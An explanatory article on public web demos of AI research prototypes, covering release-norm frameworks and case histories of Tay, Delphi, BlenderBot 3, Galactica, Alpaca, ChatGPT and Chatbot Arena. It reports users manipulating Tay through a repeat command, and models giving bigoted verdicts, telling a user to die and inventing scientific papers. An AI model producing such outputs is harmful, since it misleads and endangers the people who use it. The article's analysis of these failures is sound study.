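# Public Demos of AI Research Prototypes: Risks, Review and Release Norms

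## What is a public demo of a research prototype?

A public demo of an AI research prototype is a web page where anyone can try an unfinished AI system. The visitor types a question or uploads a picture, and the model sends back an answer, usually within seconds and free of charge. Universities, non-profit institutes and company laboratories all publish such demos, often alongside the paper that describes the system. Two of the best known are Delphi, which gave moral judgements on any situation a visitor described, and Galactica, a language model for scientific text.

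A research prototype is an AI system that researchers build to try out or demonstrate an idea, without the testing and support people expect of a product. The behaviour of the model at its centre depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, but visitors to a demo don't need them, because the model runs on a computer that the research team controls or rents and visitors receive only its replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a "system" as one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat interface. In a demo, those components determine what the model gets to read and which of its answers anyone sees.

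Developers open their work to outsiders in other ways too. Research access means giving outside researchers a model, its code or its data to study. Product deployment means offering users a system that they are meant to rely on for a stated use, with continuing support. Developers use the label "research preview" for a system that they have opened to users but still describe as experimental. Microsoft uses "preview" similarly for early-stage models that it offers to organisations for testing, and warns that it may change or remove them without notice.

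The label "research prototype" or "demo" mostly indicates how much the developer is prepared to promise. Ai2's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024), the contract for using the online services of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, list research prototypes and demos among the laboratory's AI services. They describe these services as built for experimental and research use and "not intended to be accurate or reliable".

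"Demo" and "deployment" are both broad terms. ACL's *System Demonstrations*, the call for demos at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, invites everything "from early research prototypes to mature production-ready systems", so researchers can use "demo" for showing a system at any stage of development. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings, with no condition about the system's purpose or how finished it is. A public demo plausibly meets that definition on the day its page goes live, so calling a system a demo doesn't establish that it hasn't been deployed.

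### How a demo works

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the demo of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States. Meta first described the research on a cover page and asked visitors to agree to terms that allowed it to publish selected conversations for research. Visitors then saw a page that looked like a text-messaging app.

Each visitor message first went through an input filter. The filter's two main parts were a list of suspect words and a classifier, a separate model trained on examples of toxic and hostile text to sort messages into safe and unsafe. If either part flagged the message, the bot changed the subject. For some topics, such as self-harm and covid, it had answers the team had written in advance.

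A message that passed went to the main model, which had 175 billion parameters. The model determined whether to search the internet and whether to look up notes from earlier in the conversation, then wrote a reply using anything it found. The classifier and the word list, which together formed the output filter, checked the reply before the user saw it. If the reply failed the check, the bot again changed the subject.

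The visitor could mark any reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down brought up a short list of reasons, such as "rude" or "nonsensical", after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. The demo stored the conversation unless the visitor unticked a box. Shuster and colleagues planned to remove identifying details from the stored conversations, publish them and train later versions on them. They planned to do this training in large batches, so the model did not learn from a visitor during the conversation.

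Most of these components are optional. *Gradio* (Abid, Abdalla and colleagues, 2019) presents a free software package that turns a trained model into a web page with very little code. The model keeps running on the researcher's own machine, and visitors need only a browser to exchange inputs and outputs with it over an encrypted connection. They can click a button to flag a wrong answer, which sends the input and output to the researcher. In the paper's trial, a researcher set all this up in about ten minutes. The procedure allows custom code before and after the model, where a team could add a filter, but it doesn't include a filter, terms or a consent page, so a team that wants those has to add them. The term "public demo" therefore covers both Meta's arrangement and a page that one person set up quickly.

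### Why teams build demos

The simplest reason to release a demo is to show that a result is real. Researchers can fill a paper with the ten best outputs out of a thousand, but readers who can try their own examples are harder to fool. Conferences reward working demos and sometimes require them. ACL rejects a demo submission without review if it has neither a link to a live demo nor a package that reviewers can install, unless sharing is clearly impossible, for example because the system needs special hardware. It also gives a Best Demo Award, judged partly on how complete the live system is. Attention is therefore part of the reward, although the organisers bar sales and marketing from the programme and send them to the exhibition.

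Demos can also reveal failures. The trial of Gradio paired a machine-learning researcher with a cardiologist. The model they had built to detect pacemakers in ultrasound images scored well on the usual statistics, but the cardiologist had never been able to try it. Once he had the link, he uploaded an image with a pacemaker in it, then painted over the pacemaker and resubmitted the image. The model correctly changed its answer. He then looked for failures, found that flipping an image often made the prediction wrong, and flagged those cases for the researcher. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that this was one pair of users over a short time. The tester was also an invited expert with a stake in the model, so the episode is good evidence for letting outsiders test a model but weaker evidence for opening it to everyone. Still, many of the twelve researchers the team interviewed wanted to share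 their models with the general public so that large numbers of people could test them.

A public demo can also supply training data. Developers usually pay people to have the conversations used to train a chatbot. Shuster and colleagues object that this does not scale, and that paid workers talk about what they are instructed to. They wanted "organic" users, who come by choice and ask for what they actually want. They concede that such users may not bother to give useful feedback and that some will try to sabotage the system. Other laboratories also keep this option open. Ai2, for example, reserves the right to train its models on what people type into its services, except where it specifies otherwise.

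These purposes have different requirements. A team that only wants to show a result could use a simple page and keep no log, while one that wants data needs many visitors and has to keep what they write.

### Three ways of classifying releases

Several groups have tried to classify the ways AI developers give others access to their models. In a 2022 Stanford University post, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished three, based on who receives the model and for what purpose. Developers can give outside researchers access to models, code and data; deploy a model to users to test it and collect feedback; or deploy it to end users in a product.

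A public demo belongs in the category of testing and feedback, and BlenderBot 3's chat page is a nearly perfect example. Meta also released the model's weights and code, so the project provided research access too. But a demo that only shows a result, with no log or feedback button, does not test anything. Its visitors are using the system much as they would use a product without support.

The Stanford post is also limited here because Liang and colleagues set aside user testing and products and develop their proposals, including a review board, only for research access. Some of their reasoning still applies to public demos. They propose releasing a model first to trusted colleagues, then to people whose applications are approved, and then to the general public. Access should widen at each stage only when certain conditions are met, for example that enough time has passed for analysis and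 that the model has met a safety standard. A public demo gives the general public access, so a team that hasn't run a smaller trial beforehand skips the earlier stages.

The Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, civil-society groups and academics, took a different approach in 2023. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is for organisations that train foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks. It has four types of release:

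- Closed development keeps the model inside the organisation, apart from a few outside testers.
- Research release covers models that the provider releases "in a restricted manner" to demonstrate research concepts, techniques, demos or adapted versions of existing models.
- Restricted release lets users reach the model only through an interface that the provider controls.
- Open release makes at least the weights public.

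A public demo seems to fit the category of research release, since the definition mentions demos by name. The aim of a research release is to share knowledge and let others build on it. The signs of one are that it showcases research, that commercial use would take significant further work, and that the model is less capable or robust than commercial equivalents. Any one of these may be enough. The definition excludes small individual projects, which presumably rules out the ten-minute demo by a lone student.

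Partnership on AI asks for more safeguards on a research release when the model is more capable. For a narrow model, such as one that generates music, the minimum includes an ethics review process, internal safety tests and public documentation of the model's limits and risks. It only recommends monitoring after release. Chatbots and image generators count as "advanced". For these, the minimum also includes some monitoring, a process for deciding whether to restrict or retire the model, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards before release. For models at the frontier of capability, it also asks for tests by outside researchers and a licence that prohibits harmful uses.

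Partnership on AI asks a fair amount of an academic group making a research release, but less than it asks of a provider making a restricted release. A public chatbot demo fits both types, because its purpose is research but the provider controls the interface to the model. For an advanced model under restricted release, the minimum includes content filtering, limits on how much each person can use the system, checks on who is using it, a channel for users' feedback and a procedure for reporting incidents. None of these is in the minimum for an advanced research release, so a team that classifies its demo as research can skip the practices that would most help the people who visit the page. Yet Partnership on AI says that its guidance should grow with a model's capability and availability, and a web page open to everyone is about as available as a hosted model can be. Under the guidance,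 a provider whose model falls between two levels of capability should pick the higher, but there is no such rule for a release that falls between two types.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) classifies releases by how much of a system outsiders can access, regardless of its purpose. It describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (which lets other people's programs query the model), downloadable, and fully open. A demo normally provides hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers and users can do little more than enter inputs and see outputs. Developers choose separately whether to admit everyone or only approved people, so access at the same level can be public or gated.

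A demo is easy to place on Solaiman's scale, but its level does not distinguish it from a product. Solaiman's examples of hosted access are ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses Midjourney as the example in its updated version of the scale. A demo can also occupy two levels at once, as BlenderBot 3 did when Meta hosted the chatbot and published its weights.

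Adding a web demo to a model whose weights are already public may greatly increase the number of people who can use it, even though the model ranks no higher on a scale of openness. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that running the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, takes at least $200,000 worth of processors, whereas using a demo of it requires only a browser. They therefore distinguish whether a component is available from whether people can really use it, and point out that an easy interface also helps malicious users with few computer skills. Solaiman had earlier observed that demos invite large-scale probing, which exposes flaws, but leave the developer with less control over risk.

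A public demo is as unfinished as a research release but can be as widely available as a consumer product. This raises the question of whether it carries risks, or places duties on the people who run it, that research access and ordinary products do not. Someone who thinks risk depends only on what a system can do and how many people use it will want to treat a popular demo like any other popular service. Those who think the purpose of the work also matters may want to give the researchers more freedom, or may conclude that the researchers owe visitors more because the visitors are helping with the research.

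## What happened when research demos went public?

Between 2016 and 2023, five research demos drew enough attention to leave a detailed public record: Microsoft's Tay, the Allen Institute's Delphi, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, and Stanford's Alpaca. The models behind them were far weaker than current ones, so the cases are a poor guide to what AI systems get wrong today. They are more useful for comparing how research teams expected the public to respond with how it did.

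### Tay

Microsoft opened Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, to the public on 23 March 2016. Anyone on Twitter could message it. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, described it as a research project by Microsoft's research division and the team behind its search engine, Bing. Motherboard quoted Microsoft as saying that Tay's purpose was to conduct research on "conversational understanding".

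Microsoft had some reason to be confident about Tay, because it already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, later pointed out that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay attracted.

Within hours Tay was posting racist messages, denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. This was partly because users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, as Neowin reported, which let them publish any sentence they liked under its name. Other people then shared these posts without the conversations that had produced them. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating inflammatory posts of its own.

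Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. A spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot. In his apology the next day, Lee also mentioned an attack, but he accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again. Neither the chatbot nor its model stayed available to the public.

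### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, on a page called Ask Delphi. Visitors typed in a situation or a question, clicked "Ponder" and received a short verdict such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Every answer came with a link for sharing it on Twitter.

*Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, made the judgements. The team wanted to find out whether a model could learn to predict people's moral judgements from examples, without hand-written moral rules. They hoped that such a model might eventually help other AI systems respect human norms.

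Delphi's developers had expected mostly AI researchers to visit, but the page spread across social media, and GeekWire reported three million unique queries in a few weeks. By July 2022 the total had passed four million. Both figures count questions, so the number of visitors is unknown. Some were specialists, including the psychologist Joseph Austerweil and the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who both tried Delphi for a *New York Times* report reprinted in *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?*. Many others came to see what they could get Delphi to approve of.

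#### The gap between the laboratory and the public

Delphi had done well in the team's own tests. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 examples that were not in its training data, asked three Mechanical Turk workers whether each answer was plausible, and took the majority verdict. The launch version of the paper, *Delphi* (2021), reported that the workers approved of 92.1% of the answers, and the revised version of July 2022 reported 92.8%. On the public's questions, according to GeekWire, the figure fell to a little over 80%.

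GeekWire does not say who rated the public answers or how, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. Still, a drop is unsurprising because the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, whereas visitors made up their own questions and often meant them to be hard. If the public error rate held for all three million queries, Delphi gave somewhat under 600,000 bad answers, compared with the about 240,000 predicted by the laboratory rate.

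Delphi, a research demo that gave ethical advice, produced some very bad answers once it was public. Perhaps the worst published example came from a software developer who asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and Delphi answered that she should. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported that it rated a white supremacist slogan "good" and that a tool for comparing two situations ranked being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) described a user's test of two nearly identical inputs, in which Delphi answered "It's okay" about a white man walking towards you at night but gave a racist answer about a black man.

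Visitors also found they could reverse a verdict by changing a few words. Delphi judged genocide acceptable "if it makes everybody happy", and it tolerated "having an abortion" but classed "aborting a baby" as murder. When Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save others, the answer was no for saving one person, yes for 100 and no for 101. Jiang and colleagues later published similar failures themselves, including one in which Delphi judged practising the drums fine at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30.

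Many people were trying to trip the model up, but the team's own audit suggests that it also failed without being tricked. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 plain statements with no tricks in them, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them. For statements about people's social and economic status, including those about poor and homeless people, the failure rate was about 6%.

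#### What the team changed

The team kept the demo online but added filters and warnings, removed the comparison tool, and replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates" above the answers. Dawson (2021), in *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist*, counted three software updates in the first three weeks and found that Delphi now rejected genocide even when it made everybody happy. The same test still produced "good" for the United States and "dangerous" for Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq. Jiang and colleagues also used visitors' questions to train an improved model, which then powered the public demo. The institute began revising how it reviewed new public-facing programs, but it also made Delphi the top story of its December newsletter and credited the demo with sparking wide discussion of the promise and limits of such research (AI2, 2021).

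Colin Allen, a philosopher who had co-written a book on machine morality, and Brett Karlan, a postdoctoral researcher, criticised the Delphi team in an article for the Carnegie Council. The team had admitted in a blog post that it had made mistakes and that internet users' hostility had surprised it. Allen and Karlan replied that anyone who half remembered Tay should have expected that hostility. They conceded that Delphi, unlike Tay, did not learn from its users in real time. But they worried less about pranksters than about ordinary visitors, who wouldn't look for flaws and might trust the answers of an "oracle".

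They also accused the researchers of ignoring earlier scholarship. The launch paper rejected "top-down" ethical theory in favour of "bottom-up" learning from examples, without mentioning two decades of work on combining them. This criticism seems to have influenced the research. The 2022 version cites Allen's book, argues for combining both approaches and has a philosopher, Regina Rini, as a co-author.

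### The dispute over what Delphi was for

Other critics thought Delphi could not be fixed. The blog AI Weirdness, which called Delphi ridiculously easy to break, quoted the researcher Mike Cook's view that there was "no possible 'working' version". Zeerak Talat and co-authors made the full argument in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), published within weeks of the launch, and in its conference version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022).

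Talat and colleagues' main argument depends on the distinction between descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe is right, and normative ethics, which concerns what is right. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as descriptive. Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of people's judgements could be used descriptively, much as a sociologist uses a survey. But a moral judgement ranks some ways of acting above others, so in their view a system that takes a new situation and returns "it's wrong" is engaged in normative ethics, whatever its makers intend.

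Averaging works for guesses at the weight of an ox, because the ox has a weight and the errors tend to cancel out. Talat and colleagues deny that morality has an answer of this kind to measure. If they are right, averaging people's moral opinions is a bad method. They point to parts of Europe where a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, which a model trained on local opinion might well reproduce as moral common sense. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, but people can't argue with an average. No one is clearly answerable for the average either, because the workers who supplied the original judgements have no control over how the model uses them, and its verdict on a new situation may be one that no individual holds.

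They also doubt that the training data was about morality. Asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but not really a moral judgment.

Talat and colleagues conclude that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy", so their objection does not depend on the fall from 92% to 80% or on the filters.

Jiang and colleagues respond in the 2022 version of their paper by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 and publishes the dominant view in each country. Nobody assumes that the survey's staff endorse these opinions or want readers to adopt them. They argue that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, because getting from "most people think this" to "everyone should think this" would take a further argument, which they do not make. They add that they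 never meant Delphi to be a moral authority and that people should not turn to it for ethical advice.

They also respond to the criticism that a system built from conflicting opinions can't produce coherent ethics. They point out that moral philosophers usually start from contradictory intuitions and work towards consistent principles. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that the fear of a machine authority was "an irrational response". She compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong, which does not turn the child into a moral authority.

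The comparison with a survey defends the dataset better than it defends the demo. Survey results show who was asked and how many agreed. At launch, Delphi gave neither, only a verdict under the words "Delphi says". Karlan told Futurism that people would see those words and assume moral authority, whatever the disclaimers said. The later wording, with a notice that Delphi was guessing what an average American might think, brought the page much closer to the team's own description of it. Part of the dispute was therefore about how the team presented the model, which they could fix and largely did.

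Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's scores to steer another model towards writing more moral stories, which treats people's average opinion as a standard. That may be reasonable, but it goes beyond describing what people think.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues have also shifted their position on advice slightly. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they write that Delphi is not "ready" to be an authoritative guide, and leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor might advise people directly. The code, the models and the 1.7 million judgements are public.

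### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022 to collect conversations with people who chose to use it. Visitors had to accept that the bot was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements.

Over the first weekend of BlenderBot 3's public demo, reporters and other users published conversations in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. It was also rude about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which probably contributed as much to its fame as anything else. The input and output filters did not stop any of this. A list of suspect words and a classifier for toxic language are poorly suited to catching a false claim about an election, because the claim may contain no toxic words.

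Meta left the demo running. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who directed the company's fundamental AI research, added a statement to the original announcement. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that public demos are important for building robust conversational systems and closing the gap between what such systems could then do and what a product would require. She also held that the field advances through open, reproducible research in which a wide range of people take part. By then the demo had collected 70,000 conversations. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the 260,000 messages covered by their feedback as inappropriate.

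That percentage comes to fewer than 300 messages. It supports Pineau's implicit point that the published conversations were atypical, although it covers only what users chose to report, and someone who had coaxed the bot into an offensive remark might not bother to flag it. Her main argument is that the developer has to see these failures to fix them, and that a wide public will find failures a small group won't. That doesn't depend on the percentage. It is a strong argument for a demo like BlenderBot 3, which recorded conversations, asked users what had gone wrong and fed their answers into further work, but a much weaker one for a demo that keeps no record of what its visitors do.

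The research materials also stayed available. Anyone could download the two smaller versions of the model, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter version that ran the demo.

### Galactica

Three months later, another Meta team's demo of a language model called Galactica went much worse. The model had up to 120 billion parameters and was trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks, reference works and similar texts. Meta AI and Papers with Code, a Meta-owned site that links papers to their software, launched the demo on 15 November 2022. On the demo's website, they advertised that Galactica could summarise the literature, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopaedia articles and produce scientific code. They also warned that language models make things up and that nobody should follow their advice without checking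 it.

The most vocal visitors to the Galactica demo were scientists, who tested it on subjects they knew. Galactica invented papers and sometimes attributed them to real researchers. It wrote a confidently worded encyclopaedia article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on his own field and found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that it returned nothing for queries about queer theory, racism or AIDS, all of which have large scholarly literatures. A filter meant to prevent offensive text could have caused this if it blocked whole topics.

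The critics' case rested on the style of Galactica's output, which had the vocabulary, citations and formulas of a real paper. This made its errors harder to recognize than a chatbot's insults about Mark Zuckerberg. A reader would need expert knowledge to spot Galactica's errors, and the people most likely to rely on the tool would be those who lacked it. Black warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which invented results and citations enter the literature and other researchers build on them. The critics also thought the website's promises cancelled out its warnings.

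Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica on Twitter throughout. He compared it to driver assistance in a car, saying it wouldn't write a paper for you but would reduce the mental effort of writing one. When the team took the demo down on 17 November, he said it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing it" and asked the critics whether they were happy. A year later he still blamed a Twitter mob for destroying a tool that scientists would have found useful.

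LeCun had in mind a scientist who drafts a paragraph with Galactica and then checks every citation, which gives the scientist some help and does no harm. Black was thinking of everyone else who could open the page, including people who would not check and people who wanted to deceive. Since the page was open to all, the critics had the more realistic picture of who would use it. LeCun had a better case when he complained that they treated a possible harm as if it had already happened, because three days were far too short to show whether Galactica would have corrupted anything.

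Papers with Code said it had paused the demo and that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce its results. Taking the page down stopped casual use, which had caused most of the trouble, but did little to stop a determined forger with good hardware. ChatGPT, which also made up references, appeared two weeks later and was received very differently.

Ross Taylor, first author of the Galactica paper, gave his account on the same social network in November 2023. He was proud of the research and accepted the blame for the launch. The team had only eight people, he wrote, and under the workload they overlooked the obvious. They had put a base model online without checks, meaning a model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or decline bad requests. They wanted, in part, to learn what scientists would ask such a model, and they assumed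 that visitors who had read the disclaimers would explore it in good faith, "warts and all". He said they had also led people to treat a research demo as a product by describing their long-term vision on the website.

Pineau told the technology site VentureBeat much the same that month, saying that Galactica was a research project and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver was too big. She had defended BlenderBot 3 by presenting a demo as a way to close the gap between research and product, but Meta learned from Galactica that visitors may not notice that gap.

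### Alpaca

Alpaca was a much smaller project, released on 13 March 2023 by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They started with the smallest version of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta gave researchers on request. They trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they had generated with one of OpenAI's commercial models. Generating the data and training the model cost less than $600 in total. In the team's own small comparison, Alpaca followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model.

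Alpaca's stated purpose was academic. University researchers had no good instruction-following model that they could examine in detail, and the team wanted to give them one to study problems such as false statements and toxic language. The demo was meant to show people what the model could do, and anyone could use it for non-commercial purposes. The team added a filter that relied on OpenAI's moderation service. It also added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that lets software recognise it as Alpaca's.

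In the launch announcement, the team had disclosed that the model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city had not been since the 1970s, and that it would write fluent misinformation on request. Visitors soon found similar failings. Stanford closed the demo after about a week, though no single scandal had forced it to. A spokesperson told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the demo had been meant to make the research accessible and had mostly done so, and that it was closed because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

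The spokesperson did not say how much each reason mattered. Money is a plausible motive, because every visitor's question uses computing time and a university group earns nothing from it. The admission about the filters is more interesting, because the team had judged them good enough for a public launch and changed its mind within days, without any change to the model. A year earlier, team member Percy Liang had co-written the proposal that developers should widen access to a model in stages, with checks between them, but the Alpaca demo went straight to the last stage.

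The training data and code stayed online, and other developers had already used them to build their own versions, some of which ran on a laptop. The team had warned at launch that its safeguards would not bind anyone who trained a similar model independently.

### The five cases compared

| Demo | Stated purpose | Who came | What failed | What the team did | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
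| Tay, March 2016 | Research on conversation | Twitter users, some of them hostile | Racist and Holocaust-denying posts | Withdrew it after 16 hours | Nothing |
| Delphi, October 2021 | Predicting people's moral judgements | About 3 million queries in weeks | Bigoted and dangerous verdicts, easily reversed | Added filters and warnings, retrained the model | The demo, then also code, models and data |
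| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Learning from voluntary conversations | US adults, 70,000 conversations in days | False election claims, antisemitic conspiracy theories | Kept it online and defended it | The demo and the model, the largest version on request |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Helping scientists use and write literature | Scientists and reporters | Invented papers and confident errors | Withdrew the demo after three days | The models |
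| Alpaca, March 2023 | Giving academics a model to study | Anyone, for non-commercial use | False statements, weak filters | Closed the demo after about a week | Training data and code |

In all five cases, problems appeared within hours or days, and most of the teams already knew they were possible. BlenderBot 3, Galactica and Alpaca went online with warnings that described the failures people then found. The teams misjudged how hard visitors would look for those failures and how quickly the results would spread. None could count on the audience they had in mind, whether AI researchers, cooperative chat users or careful scientists.

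How a team responded had little to do with how bad the answers were. Delphi stayed online after telling a woman that she should die, while Alpaca closed after mundane errors such as getting a capital city wrong. The teams' reasons for having a demo better explain their responses. Meta wanted a continuing supply of conversations from BlenderBot 3, and the Delphi team was using visitors' questions to improve the model. Alpaca's demo had already done what its makers wanted, so they had little reason to keep paying for it. In every case except Tay's, other people had the research materials and would keep them whether or not the web page closed.

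These five demos are on record because they made news, mostly because they went wrong. Researchers have put many other models on public web pages that drew a few dozen users and no press coverage. Some of those demos presumably failed too, without anyone noticing. The five cases therefore show how a public demo can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often demos fail.

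## When does a research preview become a product?

Thirteen days after Meta took Galactica offline, OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a research preview. Businesses now buy it for their staff, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* it passed a billion monthly users in May 2026. It clearly became a product at some point, but OpenAI never named the day. Developers have little reason to do so, because a label such as "research preview" costs nothing to keep and lowers what users expect. Anyone who wants to know whether a preview has turned into a product has to look at things an outsider can observe:

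- Stated purpose: whether the developer asks people to help test the system or advertises what they can do with it.
- Payment: whether anyone pays, and for what.
- Number of users: whether there are far more than the research could need.
- Duration: whether the release has an end date, or a question whose answer would end it.
- Reliance: whether people depend on the system enough to suffer if it vanished.
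- Staff: whether someone is there to help users and deal with failures.
- Data: whether what users type goes mainly into published research or into the developer's own models.

These signs rarely change together. Reliance probably deserves the most weight, since deploying a product means offering people something to rely on. It is also the sign developers control least, because people can come to depend on a system even after its developer has told them not to.

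### ChatGPT

ChatGPT looked like a demo by almost every test when it launched on 30 November 2022. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) asked for feedback, especially on problems it didn't know about, and said that use would be free "during the research preview", which implied that the preview would end. It warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. Screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a supplement on ChatGPT's disclaimers hosted by Springer Nature, show that OpenAI also told new users, on screens they clicked through, that the system was "not intended to give advice" and that its trainers might read their conversations.

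OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised tools, and returned to it after those failed to catch on internally. In another press report he quotes, employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million had tried it within five days. Some of the safety staff hadn't realised it had launched. According to Transcripts Wiki's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a third-party summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT, the team had planned to learn from the early data and then wind the service down.

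OpenAI soon sought something in return for the use of ChatGPT, first feedback and then money. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record that on 15 December 2022 the company began testing a daily message limit, which affected users could extend by giving feedback. On 1 February 2023 it announced a subscription at $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) looked back on the preview under the heading "Learning from the research preview" and listed professional uses such as drafting, programming help and brainstorming. Turley later recalled, in an interview that Willison quotes, that he urgently needed subscriptions because the team was "taking the product down all the time". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT pay subscription for $20 a month* adds that OpenAI was looking for ways to cover its costs and make a profit.

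February 2023 is the best single date for ChatGPT's change from research preview to product, because OpenAI then began selling subscriptions that promised access at peak times. The free preview came with no such promise.

OpenAI kept the "Free Research Preview" label on ChatGPT's free page for at least seven months after the change, even though by September 2023 it had released phone apps and an edition for large companies. In *Paying (Plus) Member*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber who relied on ChatGPT for work complained of being locked out for two days. The login link led only to a page with that label and the version date of 25 September. Henderson and colleagues, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), observed a similar mismatch between the one small line of warning shown to a paying user and OpenAI's app-store listing, which advertised "Instant Answers".

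OpenAI dropped the label some time after that and didn't record the change in its release notes. Very little else changed at the time. Users had already been able to keep their chats out of training since May 2023, and OpenAI had released the business edition that August. The next big step towards a mass audience came in April 2024, when OpenAI began allowing use without an account.

Users' reliance on ChatGPT became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models without warning. People objected so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Nobody expected such notice from Meta when it closed Galactica after three days. But OpenAI still doesn't promise accuracy. That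 same month, Turley advised people not to treat ChatGPT as their main source of information, according to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* tells users to check important health, legal and financial decisions with an expert.

Language models now give medical disclaimers much less often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of the models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025.

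The data test gives different results for different ChatGPT users, because OpenAI promises business customers that it won't train on their conversations, while other users have to opt out. Italy's privacy regulator intervened in March 2023, and Canadian regulators examined the practice at length. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal office and three provincial ones accepted that training on chats had helped improve the model's answers and that the benefit was proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. But three of the four found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent, because many people at launch did not expect a company to use their chats this way. They evidently did not infer it from the "research preview" label.

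### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena also became a business, but its visitors may hardly have noticed. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities opened it in May 2023 under the name LMSYS. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The team uses the votes to rank the models. In the early terms of use, the team called the site a research preview for non-commercial use, with limited safety measures, and reserved the right to collect conversations for research.

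The project moved to its own website in 2024, and in April 2025 its leaders announced they were forming a company. A month later the company raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million, from investors led by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's own investment office. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

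Throughout this time, visitors could still compare two answers for free, and in that respect Chatbot Arena still resembles a university demo. The main change in the terms is that visitors now agree that the company will share their conversations with the developers of the models that answer, and that it may publish them. Chatbot Arena also has customers who pay for evaluations that depend on visitors' votes, so the visitors are closer to unpaid suppliers than to users of a product.

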